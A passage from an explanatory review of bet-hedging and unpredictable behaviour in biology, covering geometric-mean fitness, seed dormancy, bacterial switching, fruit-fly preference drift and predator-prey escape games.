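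The same applies to breeding dates. If breeding slightly too early means losing the whole brood, while breeding slightly too late only produces weaker young, a bird that is unsure of the best date should aim late to improve its own expected success. Delaying further could still benefit its lineage if the best date shifted from year to year. Researchers therefore have to show that a behaviour reduces both average fitness and the variation in fitness between generations to identify it as bet-hedging.

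How often an animal chooses also affects whether a variable payoff is better than a constant one. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) compares a constant payoff of 1.8 with a variable one of 0.2 or 3.8, each with probability one half. If all individuals share the same conditions and choose once in their lives, the variable option has a geometric mean of only 0.87, although its average is 2. If an animal makes several choices before it breeds and the payoffs add up, good and bad outcomes partly cancel out within its lifetime. In this example, the two options do about equally well with five choices, and the variable option does better with more.

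Haaland and colleagues therefore expect bet-hedging mainly in decisions that an animal makes rarely and that directly affect reproduction, such as when to breed or how many eggs to lay. A foraging animal makes many small choices, and its luck at each patch of food is usually independent of other animals' luck. So shared risk is a weak explanation for random variation in everyday foraging.

### When a cue is better than hedging

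With plasticity guided by a perfect cue, every animal in the 60/40 example would leave 3 offspring in every generation, about twice the growth of the best random strategy. Real cues are sometimes wrong, and the effect depends on whether the animals share the same errors. If every animal follows a cue that is right 90% of the time, and each makes errors independently in reading it, about 90% of the lineage chooses correctly in each generation and the lineage multiplies by 2.7. Following such a cue beats the 60/40 coin toss if the cue is right more than 51% of the time. The animals' independent mistakes diversify the lineage, so it needs no separate source of randomness.

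If one warm spell misleads every animal at once, a lineage that always follows the cue will die out the first time the cue is wrong. The best strategy in this case uses the cue but still randomises. When the cue indicates *a*, conditions favour *a* 93% of the time, so the animals should choose *a* with that probability. When it indicates *b*, they should choose *b* 86% of the time. The lineage then multiplies by about 2.18 per generation, which is much better than 1.53 but worse than if the errors were independent.

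To use a cue, a cell must also devote resources to the machinery that detects it, as Lacoste and colleagues note. In the 60/40 example, even a perfect sense would not be worth having if it halved the number of offspring, because growth would fall to 1.5. Hedging without a cue is therefore most likely where conditions are hard to predict, or where the resources needed to predict them outweigh the benefit.

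### Whether the individual loses

An animal in the 60/40 lineage that chooses *b* can expect 1.2 offspring when it could have expected 1.8. In 1982 Cooper and Kaplan called this kind of randomising "adaptive coin-flipping". According to Brennan and Lo, they saw it as a form of altruism, because the individual seems to give up some of its fitness for the good of the population. Grafen interpreted it differently in 1999, using a measure of fitness that reflects the growth rate of survivors.

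The apparent sacrifice disappears if we compare an animal's number of offspring with the population's average in the same generation. Suppose 60% of a large population chooses *a*. When conditions favour *a*, the average animal leaves 1.8 offspring, so one that leaves 3 has 1.67 times the average. When conditions favour *b*, the average is 1.2, so an animal that leaves 3 has 2.5 times the average. Weighted by how often each set of conditions occurs, both actions give an expected relative fitness of 1 (0.6 × 1.67 and 0.4 × 2.5).

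If 80% of the population chose *a*, the expected relative fitness would be 0.75 for *a* and 2 for *b*. Choosing *a* would still give an animal more offspring on average, but an animal trying to maximise its expected share of the next generation would choose *b*, because offspring produced when most other animals fail make up a larger share of the population. Brennan and Lo show that the mixture is best when the two actions have the same expected relative fitness.

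In a 60/40 population, an individual has an expected relative fitness of 1 whether it chooses *a*, chooses *b* or tosses a coin. But the lineage of a rare animal that always chose *a* would die out in the first generation that favoured *b*, while the lineages that randomised would survive. Selection therefore favours lineages that mix the two actions, because they grow more in the long run.

Bet-hedging benefits other carriers of the same rule, so it doesn't require individuals to sacrifice themselves for the species. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which quantity to call "fitness". Autzen and Okasha argue that no measure is right for every model and every question. They favour choosing a measure that is highest for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. In the basic models of fluctuating environments, that measure is the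 geometric mean.

### Why a fixed mixture of types is not enough

A population could also have 60% of its members always choosing *a* and 40% always choosing *b*. If offspring always make the same choice as their parents, this population would grow as much as the coin-tossers in the first generation. But if conditions favoured *a* in that generation, only *a*-choosers would be left, and they would all die the first time conditions favoured *b*. The coin-tossers produce both kinds of behaviour in every generation, whichever choice their parents made.

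When mistakes are less severe, a mixture of types deteriorates more slowly. In Schreiber's example, if wet and dry specialists both breed true, a population that starts with 75% wet and 25% dry specialists would have about 15% dry specialists after one wet year and 9% after two. Dry years would partly reverse this. But the wet specialists have the higher geometric mean fitness, so after 100 years the ratio of dry to wet specialists would typically fall to about 1% of its starting value. The diversified genotype would still produce 25% dry specialists. This is one way selection acts differently on the two arrangements Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith compared.

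An observer who saw only one generation's behaviour could not tell a mixed population from a population of randomisers. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, point out that this makes bet-hedging hard to identify in nature. Researchers need to know whether individuals with the same genotype behave differently, and whether their offspring show the same range of behaviour.

Even then, the individuals might not choose at random. A parent could produce offspring in batches of five, with the first three always choosing *a* and the last two always choosing *b*. Each offspring's choice would be determined by its birth order, and a large lineage would grow as fast as one that tossed 60/40 coins. A small lineage would be safer with the fixed rule, because it prevents all five animals from choosing wrongly. If each tossed a coin instead, they would sometimes all make the same choice,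 and the chance that all five were wrong would be about 3.7%.

Shared risk therefore favours variation among relatives. Randomising is a simple way to produce it because individuals do not need to coordinate, but a deterministic rule works equally well if it divides the lineage in suitable proportions.

### Small populations and limited time

The geometric mean describes the eventual outcome in a very large population, which can take a long time to arrive. If a disaster occurs once in a thousand generations on average, there is a 61% chance that none will occur in the next 500. A lineage that takes no precautions could do better than its rivals throughout that period. Stearns (2000) warns that risk-prone strategies could outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or thousands of generations when variance is low and bad years are rare.

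In a finite population, one lineage may also take over or die out before long-run averages matter. Proulx and Day argue that the probability of fixation, the chance that a new variant eventually replaces all others, can then be a better guide than the geometric mean. In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) describe the traditional rule that bet-hedging should evolve if and only if it has a higher geometric mean than the existing strategy, and argue that chance effects undermine this prediction. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) report that with a difference of about 0.01 in geometric mean fitness, the outcome reverses at a population size of roughly 100.

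Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and recorded how many survived. In one comparison, one population multiplied by 0.8 or 0.75 in each generation, and the other by 0.5 or 1.2. Both had a geometric mean growth rate of about 0.775, so both were declining. After about 15 generations, the more variable population was more likely to have survived, because a run of good years can rescue a fluctuating population for a while, but steady decline reliably leads to extinction.

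In another of their simulations, a bet-hedger with a higher geometric mean survived better than a specialist for the first 30 generations, but the specialist did better after 40. The difference was so small that they needed a million simulated populations to confirm it, and every strategy in the comparison was heading for extinction. The result is good evidence that the geometric mean and the chance of survival can rank strategies differently, but it doesn't show that hedging usually fails in growing populations.

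Variation can also help a new mutant to spread. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, modelled a single mutant in a population of fixed size. If its average payoff was higher than the residents', a slightly lower average with less variation usually improved its chance of taking over. If its average payoff was lower, more variation sometimes helped, especially when conditions changed slowly, because the mutant could take over during one long favourable period. Such a mutant is a specialist whose success depends on the right conditions, not on individuals choosing at random.

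Other models suggest that the classical answer is often close to correct. Tal and Tran modelled a contest between two lineages, in which the winner is the one that survives a set number of generations and is larger at the end. When the risk of extinction was low, the mixture that maximises long-run growth was the equilibrium strategy for any number of generations. *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* reports that the best rate of switching between two forms in a finite population closely matches the best rate in an infinite one, across a tenfold range of population sizes.

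*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates a population whose strategies can evolve. Each individual takes one of two forms at birth, with a probability inherited from its parent, and rare mutations change that probability. The environment switches at random between two states, and the population cannot exceed a fixed size. In the first version of the model, one form multiplies quickly in good conditions but dies quickly in harsh ones, while the other multiplies slowly and rarely dies. A population grows fastest when about 80% of newborns take the first form, but its risk of extinction is lowest when almost none do.

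Large populations evolved towards the mixture that maximised growth, while small ones settled on safer mixtures with fewer fast-growing individuals. Population size mattered because harsh periods shrink a population by a roughly constant proportion per unit of time, so a larger population can survive a longer harsh period. Since very long harsh periods are rare, the risk of extinction falls quickly as population size increases, and which strategy prevails then depends mainly on growth.

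In a second version, each form did well in one environment and badly in the other. Growth was again fastest when about 80% of newborns took the first form, but extinction was least likely when each newborn had an even chance of taking either form, and small populations evolved towards that. In the first version, by contrast, extinction was least likely when nearly every newborn took the same form.

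## Evidence for bet-hedging in seeds, bacteria and flies

Researchers can set how often conditions change and what each form gains or loses in a simulation, but in a living species they have to measure these things. Simons (2009), in *Fluctuating natural selection accounts for the evolution of diversification bet hedging*, points out that high variance among individuals is not in itself evidence of bet-hedging. Genetic differences, unnoticed cues and imprecision can also produce it.

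A complete demonstration of bet-hedging would show that a varied lineage has lower average fitness than a uniform one, but steadier fitness between generations and faster long-run growth. Few studies measure all of this, so Simons proposed a graded scale of evidence. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*. The weakest evidence is a description of a trait that might hedge bets. The next level is measurements showing that the relevant conditions vary, followed by signs that genotypes differ in how variable they are. Stronger studies show that the variants differ in fitness, or that varying raises geometric mean fitness when conditions fluctuate. The strongest show that the amount of variation matches what theory predicts from the fluctuations.

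The definition of bet-hedging behind these tests is in dispute. *The foundations of bet hedging* finds problems with both the orthodox definition and a more liberal one that Yasui proposed in 2022.

### Seeds that wait

Some seeds stay dormant in the soil even when conditions allow germination, and sprout in a later year. If drought kills every seedling one year, the dormant seeds can replace them. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* describes germination timing as the best-studied example of bet-hedging in plants.

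Cohen worked out in 1966 how many seeds should wait. In a simple version of the model, a fraction *g* of a lineage's seeds germinates each year. In a good year, which comes with probability *q*, each germinated seed produces *Y* new seeds, and in a bad year it produces none. Each dormant seed survives the year with probability *s*. The lineage therefore multiplies by *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s* in a good year and by (1 − *g*)*s* in a bad one. Its geometric mean fitness is highest when

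*g* = (*qY* − *s*)/(*Y* − *s*)

provided that this number is above zero. When *Y* is large, the best fraction is close to *q*. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, give the same rule of thumb, that the best germination fraction roughly equals the chance of a good year.

Suppose that half of all years are good, that each germinated seed yields 20 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if about 48% of its seeds germinate each year. It multiplies by 10 in good years and shrinks to 0.47 of its size in bad ones, so it typically grows by a factor of 2.17 a year. A lineage that germinates all its seeds has a higher average growth factor, 10 rather than 5.2, but it dies out in the first bad year.

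Cohen's model implies that plants whose success varies more from year to year should keep a larger fraction of their seeds dormant. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises a test of this that Venable published in 2007, using 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Reproduction among the hill's annuals, plants that live for a single season, varied mainly with growing-season rainfall. Some species were much more sensitive to rainfall than others, and a smaller fraction of these species' seeds germinated each year.

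That result gets the direction right but not the amount. In 2014 Gremer and Venable used long-term data on 12 species of Sonoran Desert annuals to calculate the germination fraction that no other fraction could outcompete, and compared it with the fraction that germinated in the field. The two fractions agreed closely only when the models included competition between plants. The models also correctly predicted low germination in species whose dormant seeds survive well and whose seedlings have very uneven success.

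This is the strongest kind of evidence on Simons's scale, though part of it is calculation. Gremer and Venable had field data on survival and seed production, and used models to work out how plants with other germination fractions would have done. Simons's own field test of *Lobelia inflata*, a wild plant, found that selection on germination time fluctuated enough to account for how much germination time varied among its seeds.

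Some of the variation in germination is plasticity. Clauss and Venable note that bet-hedging models usually predict a single best germination fraction for a population, whereas real fractions depend on the conditions when the seeds could germinate. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within-and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, found that the plants both respond to cues and hedge their bets. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, describes work by Cuello and colleagues on how shifting rainfall alters the best germination strategy. In the example above, if good years fell from 50% to 40% of all years, the best fraction would fall from 48% to 37%.

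A fixed rule that divides seeds in the right proportions, such as giving half of them thicker coats, could work just as well as chance for determining which seeds delay germination.

### Bacteria that stop growing

Many populations of bacteria include a few cells that have stopped growing. Antibiotics that kill growing cells often leave these cells, called persisters, alive, and their descendants are as vulnerable to the drug as the original population. In 2004 Balaban and colleagues watched individual *Escherichia coli* cells before, during and after a dose of antibiotic. The survivors had been growing slowly or not at all before the dose, so their dormancy was not a response to the drug.

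Dormant cells do not divide, but if one cell in 10,000 is dormant at any time, the population grows only about 0.01% more slowly. An antibiotic dose that killed every growing cell would still leave 10,000 survivors in a population of 100 million.

In *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) find the case for persistence as an adaptation compelling, because the best rate of switching into and out of dormancy depends on how often conditions change. They also caution that random switching needs no evolutionary explanation where it is just a product of molecular noise.

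### Evolving a random switch

Beaumont, Rainey and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with bacteria that did not visibly switch between forms. Their experiment, published in 2009, used *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and imitated what an immune system does to an infection. Once the immune system recognises the common form of a bacterium, it destroys that form, and the population regrows from rare forms that escaped.

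The researchers founded 12 lines with cells that form smooth colonies and grew each line in still broth for three days. They then spread a sample on plates, where each cell grew into a colony, and discarded every colony of the founding type. They picked one colony at random from the most common new type and used it to start a second round in shaken broth. They continued to alternate still and shaken broth, and at the end of each round they excluded the type that had founded that round.

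In the ninth round of this treatment, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between forming opaque and translucent colonies. Streaking a colony of either type across a fresh plate produced colonies of both types.

Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, worked out how one of these lines evolved switching. The line had acquired nine mutations, and the last, a single-letter change in *carB*, caused the switching. This gene encodes part of an enzyme that cells use to make pyrimidines, which are components of DNA and RNA. The mutation reduced the cells' supply of UTP, a molecule they can use to make either genetic material or a thick outer capsule. Cells with relatively high pyrimidine levels make genetic material, and those with lower levels make capsules, so small chance differences can push genetically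 identical cells into different states. Opaque colonies consist mainly of cells with capsules, and translucent ones mainly of cells without.

The *carB* mutation also caused switching when the team put it into the original strain. Deleting *ndk*, another gene in the same pathway, increased the number of cells with capsules even without the *carB* mutation. Gallie and colleagues conclude that the original bacteria already had the working parts of a switch, which the mutation exposed.

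Switching had a drawback, since the *carB* mutants grew more slowly than their immediate ancestors. But even a fast-growing cell could not go on to the next round if its colony looked like the one that had started the current round. Switching lines produced a different type in every round, without the new mutation that other lines needed each time. Starting each round from one colony also removed the usual disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring.

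Rainey and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not prove that the exclusion rule and the single-colony restart caused switching to evolve. Simulations by Libby and Rainey support the idea, since rare switchers could replace a population of non-switchers despite growing more slowly, across a wide range of switching and growth rates. Other researchers put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of simpler alternating selection and saw no new switchers evolve, although seven rounds would not have been enough in the *Pseudomonas* experiment either.

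The experiment is strong evidence that selection can favour random switching where none was visible before, but only weak evidence that ordinary changes in the weather would do the same. The bacteria had to differ from whatever form was common, and in Libby and Rainey's simulations this mattered more than how well the new forms suited their surroundings. This kind of selection is more like that imposed by an immune system or a predator than that imposed by a drought.

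### Flies with different preferences

Research on fruit flies bears more directly on whether animals should act unpredictably, because dormancy and capsules are not behaviour in the usual sense. For *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (2015), Kain, Zhang and colleagues bred flies from a single female caught in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and put each fly in a tube that was half lit and half shaded. They shook the tubes every ten minutes to make the flies move, and later photographed where each fly had settled.

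The 219 flies made 24 choices each and rested in the light 32% of the time on average. If every fly had chosen the light with that probability, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.095. The actual figure was 0.13, and Kain and colleagues attribute 44% of the variance to differences between individuals. They also placed 41 flies in tubes that ranged from 18°C at one end to 30°C at the other. The average preferred temperature had an estimated standard deviation of 1.4°C across flies.

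These preferences lasted at least until the next day, with correlations of 0.71 for light and 0.48 for temperature. If they are a form of bet-hedging, chance acts mainly while the fly develops, and the adult may be fairly predictable. A lineage could therefore benefit from randomness without any of its members behaving erratically from moment to moment.

Kain and colleagues next tested whether the differences were genetic. They mated light-preferring flies with each other, and did the same with shade-preferring flies, and found no difference between the two sets of offspring. The estimated heritability was −0.026, with a standard error of 0.048. This test was limited because the parents came from a line that had been through ten generations of brother–sister mating and had little genetic variation left to pass on. Better evidence is that the inbred flies varied as much as flies from the original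 line, which is hard to explain if genetic differences caused most of the variation. Kain and colleagues accept that both preferences are heritable in more diverse populations.

To test whether such variation could be useful, they simulated flies living through a Boston breeding season, from April to October. Warmth speeds up a fly's development, which is fastest at 25°C, but shortens its adult life. In one version, each new fly inherited its mother's preference exactly. In the other, they drew each fly's preference at random from the distribution they had measured.

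Random preferences gave a population just over 2% larger at the end of the season than inherited preferences did. In the cool spring, selection favoured flies that sought warmth, because their young matured sooner. If preferences were inherited, the population then entered the hot summer with too many warmth-seeking flies. When temperatures were constant, the advantage of random preferences disappeared.

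Adding cloud cover and the actual temperatures of 2007 to 2010 reduced the advantage of random preferences over inherited ones to around 0.2%. Across 3,000 simulated seasons with realistic weather, random preferences did better 68% of the time. They never gained more than about 1% in a season and sometimes lost about 2%, but the small gains added up over many years. Warming of 2°C was enough to make inheritance the better strategy, because the population could then keep adapting in the same direction.

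The main comparison is between two ways of producing varied flies, so it does not directly test whether varied flies do better than uniform ones. Kain and colleagues found in a further analysis that an intermediate amount of variation gave the largest populations. But they had no field data on birth and death rates, so they chose values that kept both the population size and the average preference steady over a typical season. The flies therefore start out well adapted to an average year, which leaves less room for inheritance to improve them.

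Krams and colleagues compared flies from Finland and Kenya, and found that the strains differed in how much their light preferences varied, even when kept in the laboratory. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland, as a bet-hedging explanation would require. But Krams and colleagues claim only the three weakest kinds of evidence on Simons's scale, and describe the idea that light preference affects fitness as speculation.

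### Preferences that drift during life

A fly's habits also change as it gets older. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, studied whether individual flies tend to turn left or right. They placed each of 252 flies alone in a circular arena and recorded which way it circled. The recordings lasted up to 30 days according to the paper's results, but up to 14 according to its methods section. Each fly's bias shifted over periods ranging from seconds to much of its life. No single rhythm, including a daily one, explained the changes.

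Maloney and colleagues then tested about 1,100 flies from ten inbred lines. They put the flies in Y-shaped mazes three times a week for three weeks and recorded how often each turned right. In outline, their statistical model treats a fly's bias *b* on one day as what remains of the previous day's bias plus a random change:

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *φb*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *φ* is the fraction of the bias that persists from one day to the next, and *e* is the random change. If *φ* were 0.9, about 35% of a fly's original bias would remain after ten days, and the rest of its bias would come from later changes. The model separately estimates how much flies differ at the start of adulthood, which Maloney and colleagues call bet-hedging, and how large the daily changes are, which they call drift. However, measuring variation does not show that it functions as bet-hedging.

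The ten lines differed in both quantities, and a line with large initial differences did not necessarily drift much. This suggests that partly separate genetic mechanisms control the two, so selection could change one without the other, although the result does not show that it has. Maloney and colleagues argue that drift cannot be strongly harmful, or selection would have removed the gene variants that increase it. They accept that drift may be a neutral side effect of another trait.

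Serotonin, a chemical that alters the activity of nerve cells, seems to keep a fly's habits stable. Maloney and colleagues fed some flies a drug that blocks serotonin production and others a substance the body turns into serotonin. Both treatments increased drift, while initial differences between flies stayed about the same. Mutant flies with a disabled serotonin gene turned less consistently from one day to the next, but the statistical model showed no clear increase in drift.

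### When drifting might pay

Maloney and colleagues give a simple argument that drift could be useful. Suppose the environment has two states and changes from one to the other with probability *p* in each period. Only animals whose behaviour matches the environment survive. As in the 60/40 example, the lineage grows fastest when the probabilities match, so the fraction of survivors that switches behaviour each period should equal *p*. If the environment changes in one period out of ten, 10% of the animals should switch. If none switches, the first change kills them all. If 10% switch, about 72% of the population typically survives each period, compared with 50% if every animal chooses its behaviour by tossing a fair coin.

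Their fuller simulation allows preferences and conditions to vary by degrees, and adds births and a minimum age for breeding. A fly's chance of surviving each day depends on how closely its preference fits that day's conditions. The best strategy depends on how fast conditions fluctuate:

- When fluctuations are very fast, every fly should stay close to the preference that suits average conditions. Good and bad days quickly cancel out, so moving away from the average brings no lasting benefit. The same is true when fluctuations are small.
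- When fluctuations are larger and somewhat slower, drift does best. Conditions may change several times before a fly can breed, and a fly with a fixed extreme preference is likely to die during one of the periods that do not suit it.
- When fluctuations are slower still, differences fixed early in life do best. A fly that starts with a suitable preference may be able to keep it until it has bred, so drifting would only make the match worse.

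The speeds are relative to the time flies take to mature, and later maturity makes drift more valuable. In one of the simulations with real weather records, rapid changes in humidity at a river in Colorado favoured drift. The mainly seasonal changes in temperature at Longreach in Australia favoured fixed differences.

Maloney and colleagues ran the model on many such records, covering 43 kinds of measurement from 118,618 sites. In the model, some drift was beneficial for about 12% of the records. However, they rescaled each record to a chosen amplitude, so the strength of selection was an assumption. They observed changes in flies' turning but did not measure whether a fly's tendency to turn left or right affects its survival, so the benefit of drift comes only from the model. Biologists could test the prediction that species which take longer to mature drift more than faster-maturing ones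 facing the same fluctuations.

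## Being unpredictable to predators and rivals

A predator can learn what its prey usually does and change its attack, whereas a drought comes whether or not a plant's seeds have germinated. Unpredictable behaviour can protect the individual itself against an opponent that learns, even if its risks are independent of its relatives' risks.

### A game of escape

Suppose a prey animal must flee left or right, and the predator must commit to one side before seeing which way the prey goes. If the predator guesses wrong, the prey always survives. If it guesses correctly, the prey survives with probability 0.6 on the left, where the cover is better, and 0.2 on the right.

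| Prey's chance of survival | Predator guesses left | Predator guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Prey flees left | 0.6 | 1 |
| Prey flees right | 1 | 0.2 |

Once the predator has learnt its habit, an animal that always flees left survives 60% of attacks, and one that always flees right survives 20%. An animal that flees left with probability *p* survives with probability

0.6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.4*p*

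if the predator guesses left, and

*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

if the predator guesses right. A predator that knows *p* will make whichever guess gives the prey the lower chance. Survival against a left guess falls as *p* rises, while survival against a right guess goes up, so the prey's guaranteed survival is highest where the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 2/3, where the prey survives 73% of attacks whatever the predator guesses.

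A predator that correctly guesses which way the prey will flee kills it with probability 0.8 on the right and 0.4 on the left, so the prey should run right half as often as left. If the prey chose each direction equally often, the predator could always guess that it would flee right, and the prey would survive only 60% of attacks, the same as if it always fled left.

The predator has to randomise as well. If it guesses left with probability *q*, prey that flee left survive with probability 1 − 0.4*q*, and prey that flee right survive with probability 0.2 + 0.8*q*. Prey do best by always fleeing right when *q* is above 2/3, and by always fleeing left when *q* is below 2/3. When *q* is 2/3, they survive 73% of attacks in either direction, so they have no reason to prefer one. The predator has no reason to prefer one guess either, since it catches 27% of the prey with both.

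This is an equilibrium because neither animal can gain by changing its mixture. Neither would lose by changing it either, as long as the opponent carried on as before. The prey's mixture matters only because a predator that learns could exploit a different one. The argument about nest sites doesn't apply here, because the chance of surviving on the left falls from 1 to 0.6 if the predator comes to expect the prey there.

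If the predator does not respond, the nest-site argument applies again. Against a predator that guesses by tossing a fair coin, prey that always flee left have a 0.8 chance of survival, compared with 0.73 for the mixture. Against one that always guesses left, fleeing right is safe. Randomising is not always worthwhile even against a predator that learns. If the right-hand side were so exposed that half of the animals died there even when the predator guessed wrong, the prey should always flee left, because their lowest chance of survival there (0.6) would be better than their highest on the right (0.5).

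### Why selection may still not produce randomisers

The calculation gives the best mixture of escapes, but no individual has to produce that mixture itself. If two thirds of the prey always flee left and one third always flee right, a predator that can't tell them apart faces the same mixture. When the predator guesses left two thirds of the time, both kinds of prey survive 73% of attacks. An animal that randomised would survive just as often, so selection would not favour it over the others.

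If predators learnt the habits of individual animals, left-runners would survive 60% of later attacks and right-runners 20%, an average of about 47%, while randomisers would still survive 73%. Selection for randomising individuals is therefore strongest when the same predator attacks the same animal repeatedly and the animal often escapes.

A theorem that the economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 raises another difficulty. If two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, and each knows its own role, no randomising strategy can be evolutionarily stable. In the hawk–dove game without roles, a mixture of fighting and giving way can be stable, because as fighting becomes more common, fighters meet each other more often and get hurt. When the animals have roles, selection can lead to a deterministic rule instead, such as fighting when you are the owner and giving way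 when you are the intruder.

In the escape game, prey never play against other prey. Suppose all the prey flee left two thirds of the time, and a mutant appears that always flees left. As long as the predators keep to their own mixture, the mutant survives exactly as often as the rest. Its descendants never meet one another as opponents, so becoming more common does not directly harm them. An evolutionarily stable strategy has to do better than a rare alternative, and the randomising strategy only does as well as this mutant. Selten's theorem implies that nothing in the game itself reliably pushes a population back to the mixture after it drifts away by chance, but it doesn't imply that selection will remove randomisers.

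Predators would eventually respond to such a departure, but simple models of selection suggest that their response need not restore the equilibrium. Let *x* be the fraction of prey that always flee left and *y* the fraction of predators that always guess left. In a standard model, each type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the other:

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(0.8 − 1.2*y*)

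rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1.2*x* − 0.8)

When more than two thirds of the prey run left, predators that guess left become more common. Once left-guessers exceed two thirds of the predators, right-running prey start to spread. Guessing left then becomes less successful than guessing right, so the predators shift to the right and left-running prey recover. The populations cycle around the equilibrium without getting closer to it, because the quantity *x*²(1 − *x*)*y*²(1 − *y*) stays constant, where *x* is the share of prey that run left and *y* is the share of predators that guess left. If 90% of the prey start as left-runners and two thirds of the predators guess left, the share of left-runners will swing between 90% and about 35% forever. That share averages two thirds over a full cycle, although no animal in the model randomises.

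Such cycles could favour randomisers indirectly, through bet-hedging. Suppose all predators guess left in one generation and only a third do in the next, and each prey animal faces one attack. Left-runners survive at rates of 0.6 and 0.87, and right-runners at rates of 1 and 0.47. Both average 0.73, but their geometric means are only 0.72 and 0.68. A lineage whose members flee left two thirds of the time survives at a rate of 0.73 in every generation, so it would slowly outgrow both. But as it became common, the cycles would weaken and its advantage would shrink.

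### Protean behaviour and its tests

Many animals take irregular paths when a predator attacks. Chance and Russell, and then Humphries and Driver in 1970, called such behaviour "protean". The movement is too irregular for a predator to predict in detail where its prey will be or what it will do. Richardson, Dickinson and colleagues (2018), in *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy*, give examples such as zigzagging pufferfish and desert lizards, and mantises that turn sharply and make powered dives. They also distinguish protean movement in response to a known threat from a passive form that works as insurance. Many flies and butterflies, for example, fly erratically all the time, which may protect them from predators they haven't noticed.

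In *Escape path complexity and its context dependency in Pacific blue-eyes (Pseudomugil signifer)*, Herbert-Read, Ward and colleagues (2017) found that the paths of these small fish rapidly became more complex after a simulated attack. Complexity stayed high for at least ten seconds and rose more when the attack was close. This fits the idea that the fish are avoiding prediction, but it doesn't show that more complex paths help them survive.

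Researchers have used people as predators to test whether unpredictable prey are harder to catch, because people can follow instructions and chase computer-generated prey. In an early experiment that Richardson and colleagues describe, people found it harder to catch prey that turned through a wide range of angles than prey that turned through a narrow range. However, both kinds of prey turned at random, so sharper turns rather than unpredictability could explain the result.

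Richardson and colleagues separated these possibilities more carefully. Forty students wearing virtual-reality headsets tried to keep a small circle on a black sphere, which represented prey, as it moved around them for ten seconds. The sphere travelled in straight lines between turns. Its speed, the distance between turns and the turning angle were each fixed at a low value, fixed at a high value or drawn at random from the range between them, which gave 27 kinds of prey.

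The students tracked the sphere less accurately when its path was more complex. Making more of the three elements random also reduced accuracy, but only modestly. Prey with no random elements typically moved in a spiral, and many were as hard to track as erratic prey. Speed had a more consistent effect. Under every turning rule, fast prey were the hardest to track, followed by prey of varying speed and then slow prey. Random turning angles made prey harder to track than each of the two fixed angles did, but only when the prey was fast.

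A spiral is predictable in principle, but the students had only ten seconds to work it out. A predator that met the same spiral every day might learn to intercept it, so the experiment tests how hard a path is to follow more than how hard a habit is to learn. The students also only had to keep the sphere in view, not catch it.

Real prey can also watch the predator and respond. In *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (Sandhu, Gulrez and Mansell, 2020), 40 people played predator or prey in pairs, moving markers across a board one step per metronome beat. The prey either chose its own route or followed a printed path that was a regular wave, partly random or random. Prey that chose their own route kept the greatest average distance from the predator, and Sandhu and colleagues suggest that people naturally try to maximise that distance, whether or not the result is predictable. The printed paths did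 not change with the predator's position, so this advantage shows the value of reacting to a predator, but it does not rule out a further benefit from varying those reactions.

### Desert rodents

*Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (2017), by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, compares jerboas and jirds, desert rodents that live in the same places. Jerboas hop, skip and run on two legs, while jirds run on four. Owls and snakes catch such rodents by striking where they expect the animal to be, so an erratic path should be especially useful.

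Moore and colleagues caught wild animals, simulated attacks on them in enclosures in their natural habitat, and measured the unpredictability of their movements as entropy. If an animal can move to any of several positions, and moves to position *i* with probability *p*(*i*), the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log *p*(*i*)

Entropy is zero when the animal always moves in the same way, and highest when all its possible moves are equally likely. For movements that vary continuously, the equivalent measure can be negative, so only the differences between species matter. The five-toed jerboa *Allactaga elater* scored −9.9, the three-toed jerboa *Dipus sagitta* scored −12.6 and the jirds scored −13.9. The five-toed jerboa was clearly less predictable than the jirds, but the difference between the three-toed jerboa and the jirds was not statistically significant (*P* ≈ 0.06).

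The jerboas also spent more time in the open part of the enclosure. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that jerboas are better at evading predators, since an animal that can escape easily has less need to stay near shelter. But no predator attacked them in the enclosure. Besides being less predictable than jirds, jerboas leap higher and accelerate more from step to step, and either ability could make open ground safer. With only three kinds of rodent to compare, the study cannot separate these explanations.

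### Predators that adjust

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested unpredictability against real predators. They trained blue acara cichlids, fish that hunt guppies in the wild, to take food from an artificial prey item. A robot under the tank moved the item with magnets and made it flee in a straight line when a fish came within 27 centimetres. For some fish, the prey always fled at the same angle to their approach, while for others it fled at a random angle each time. Each fish had up to 20 trials, and the fish triggered an escape in 524 of the 540 in total.

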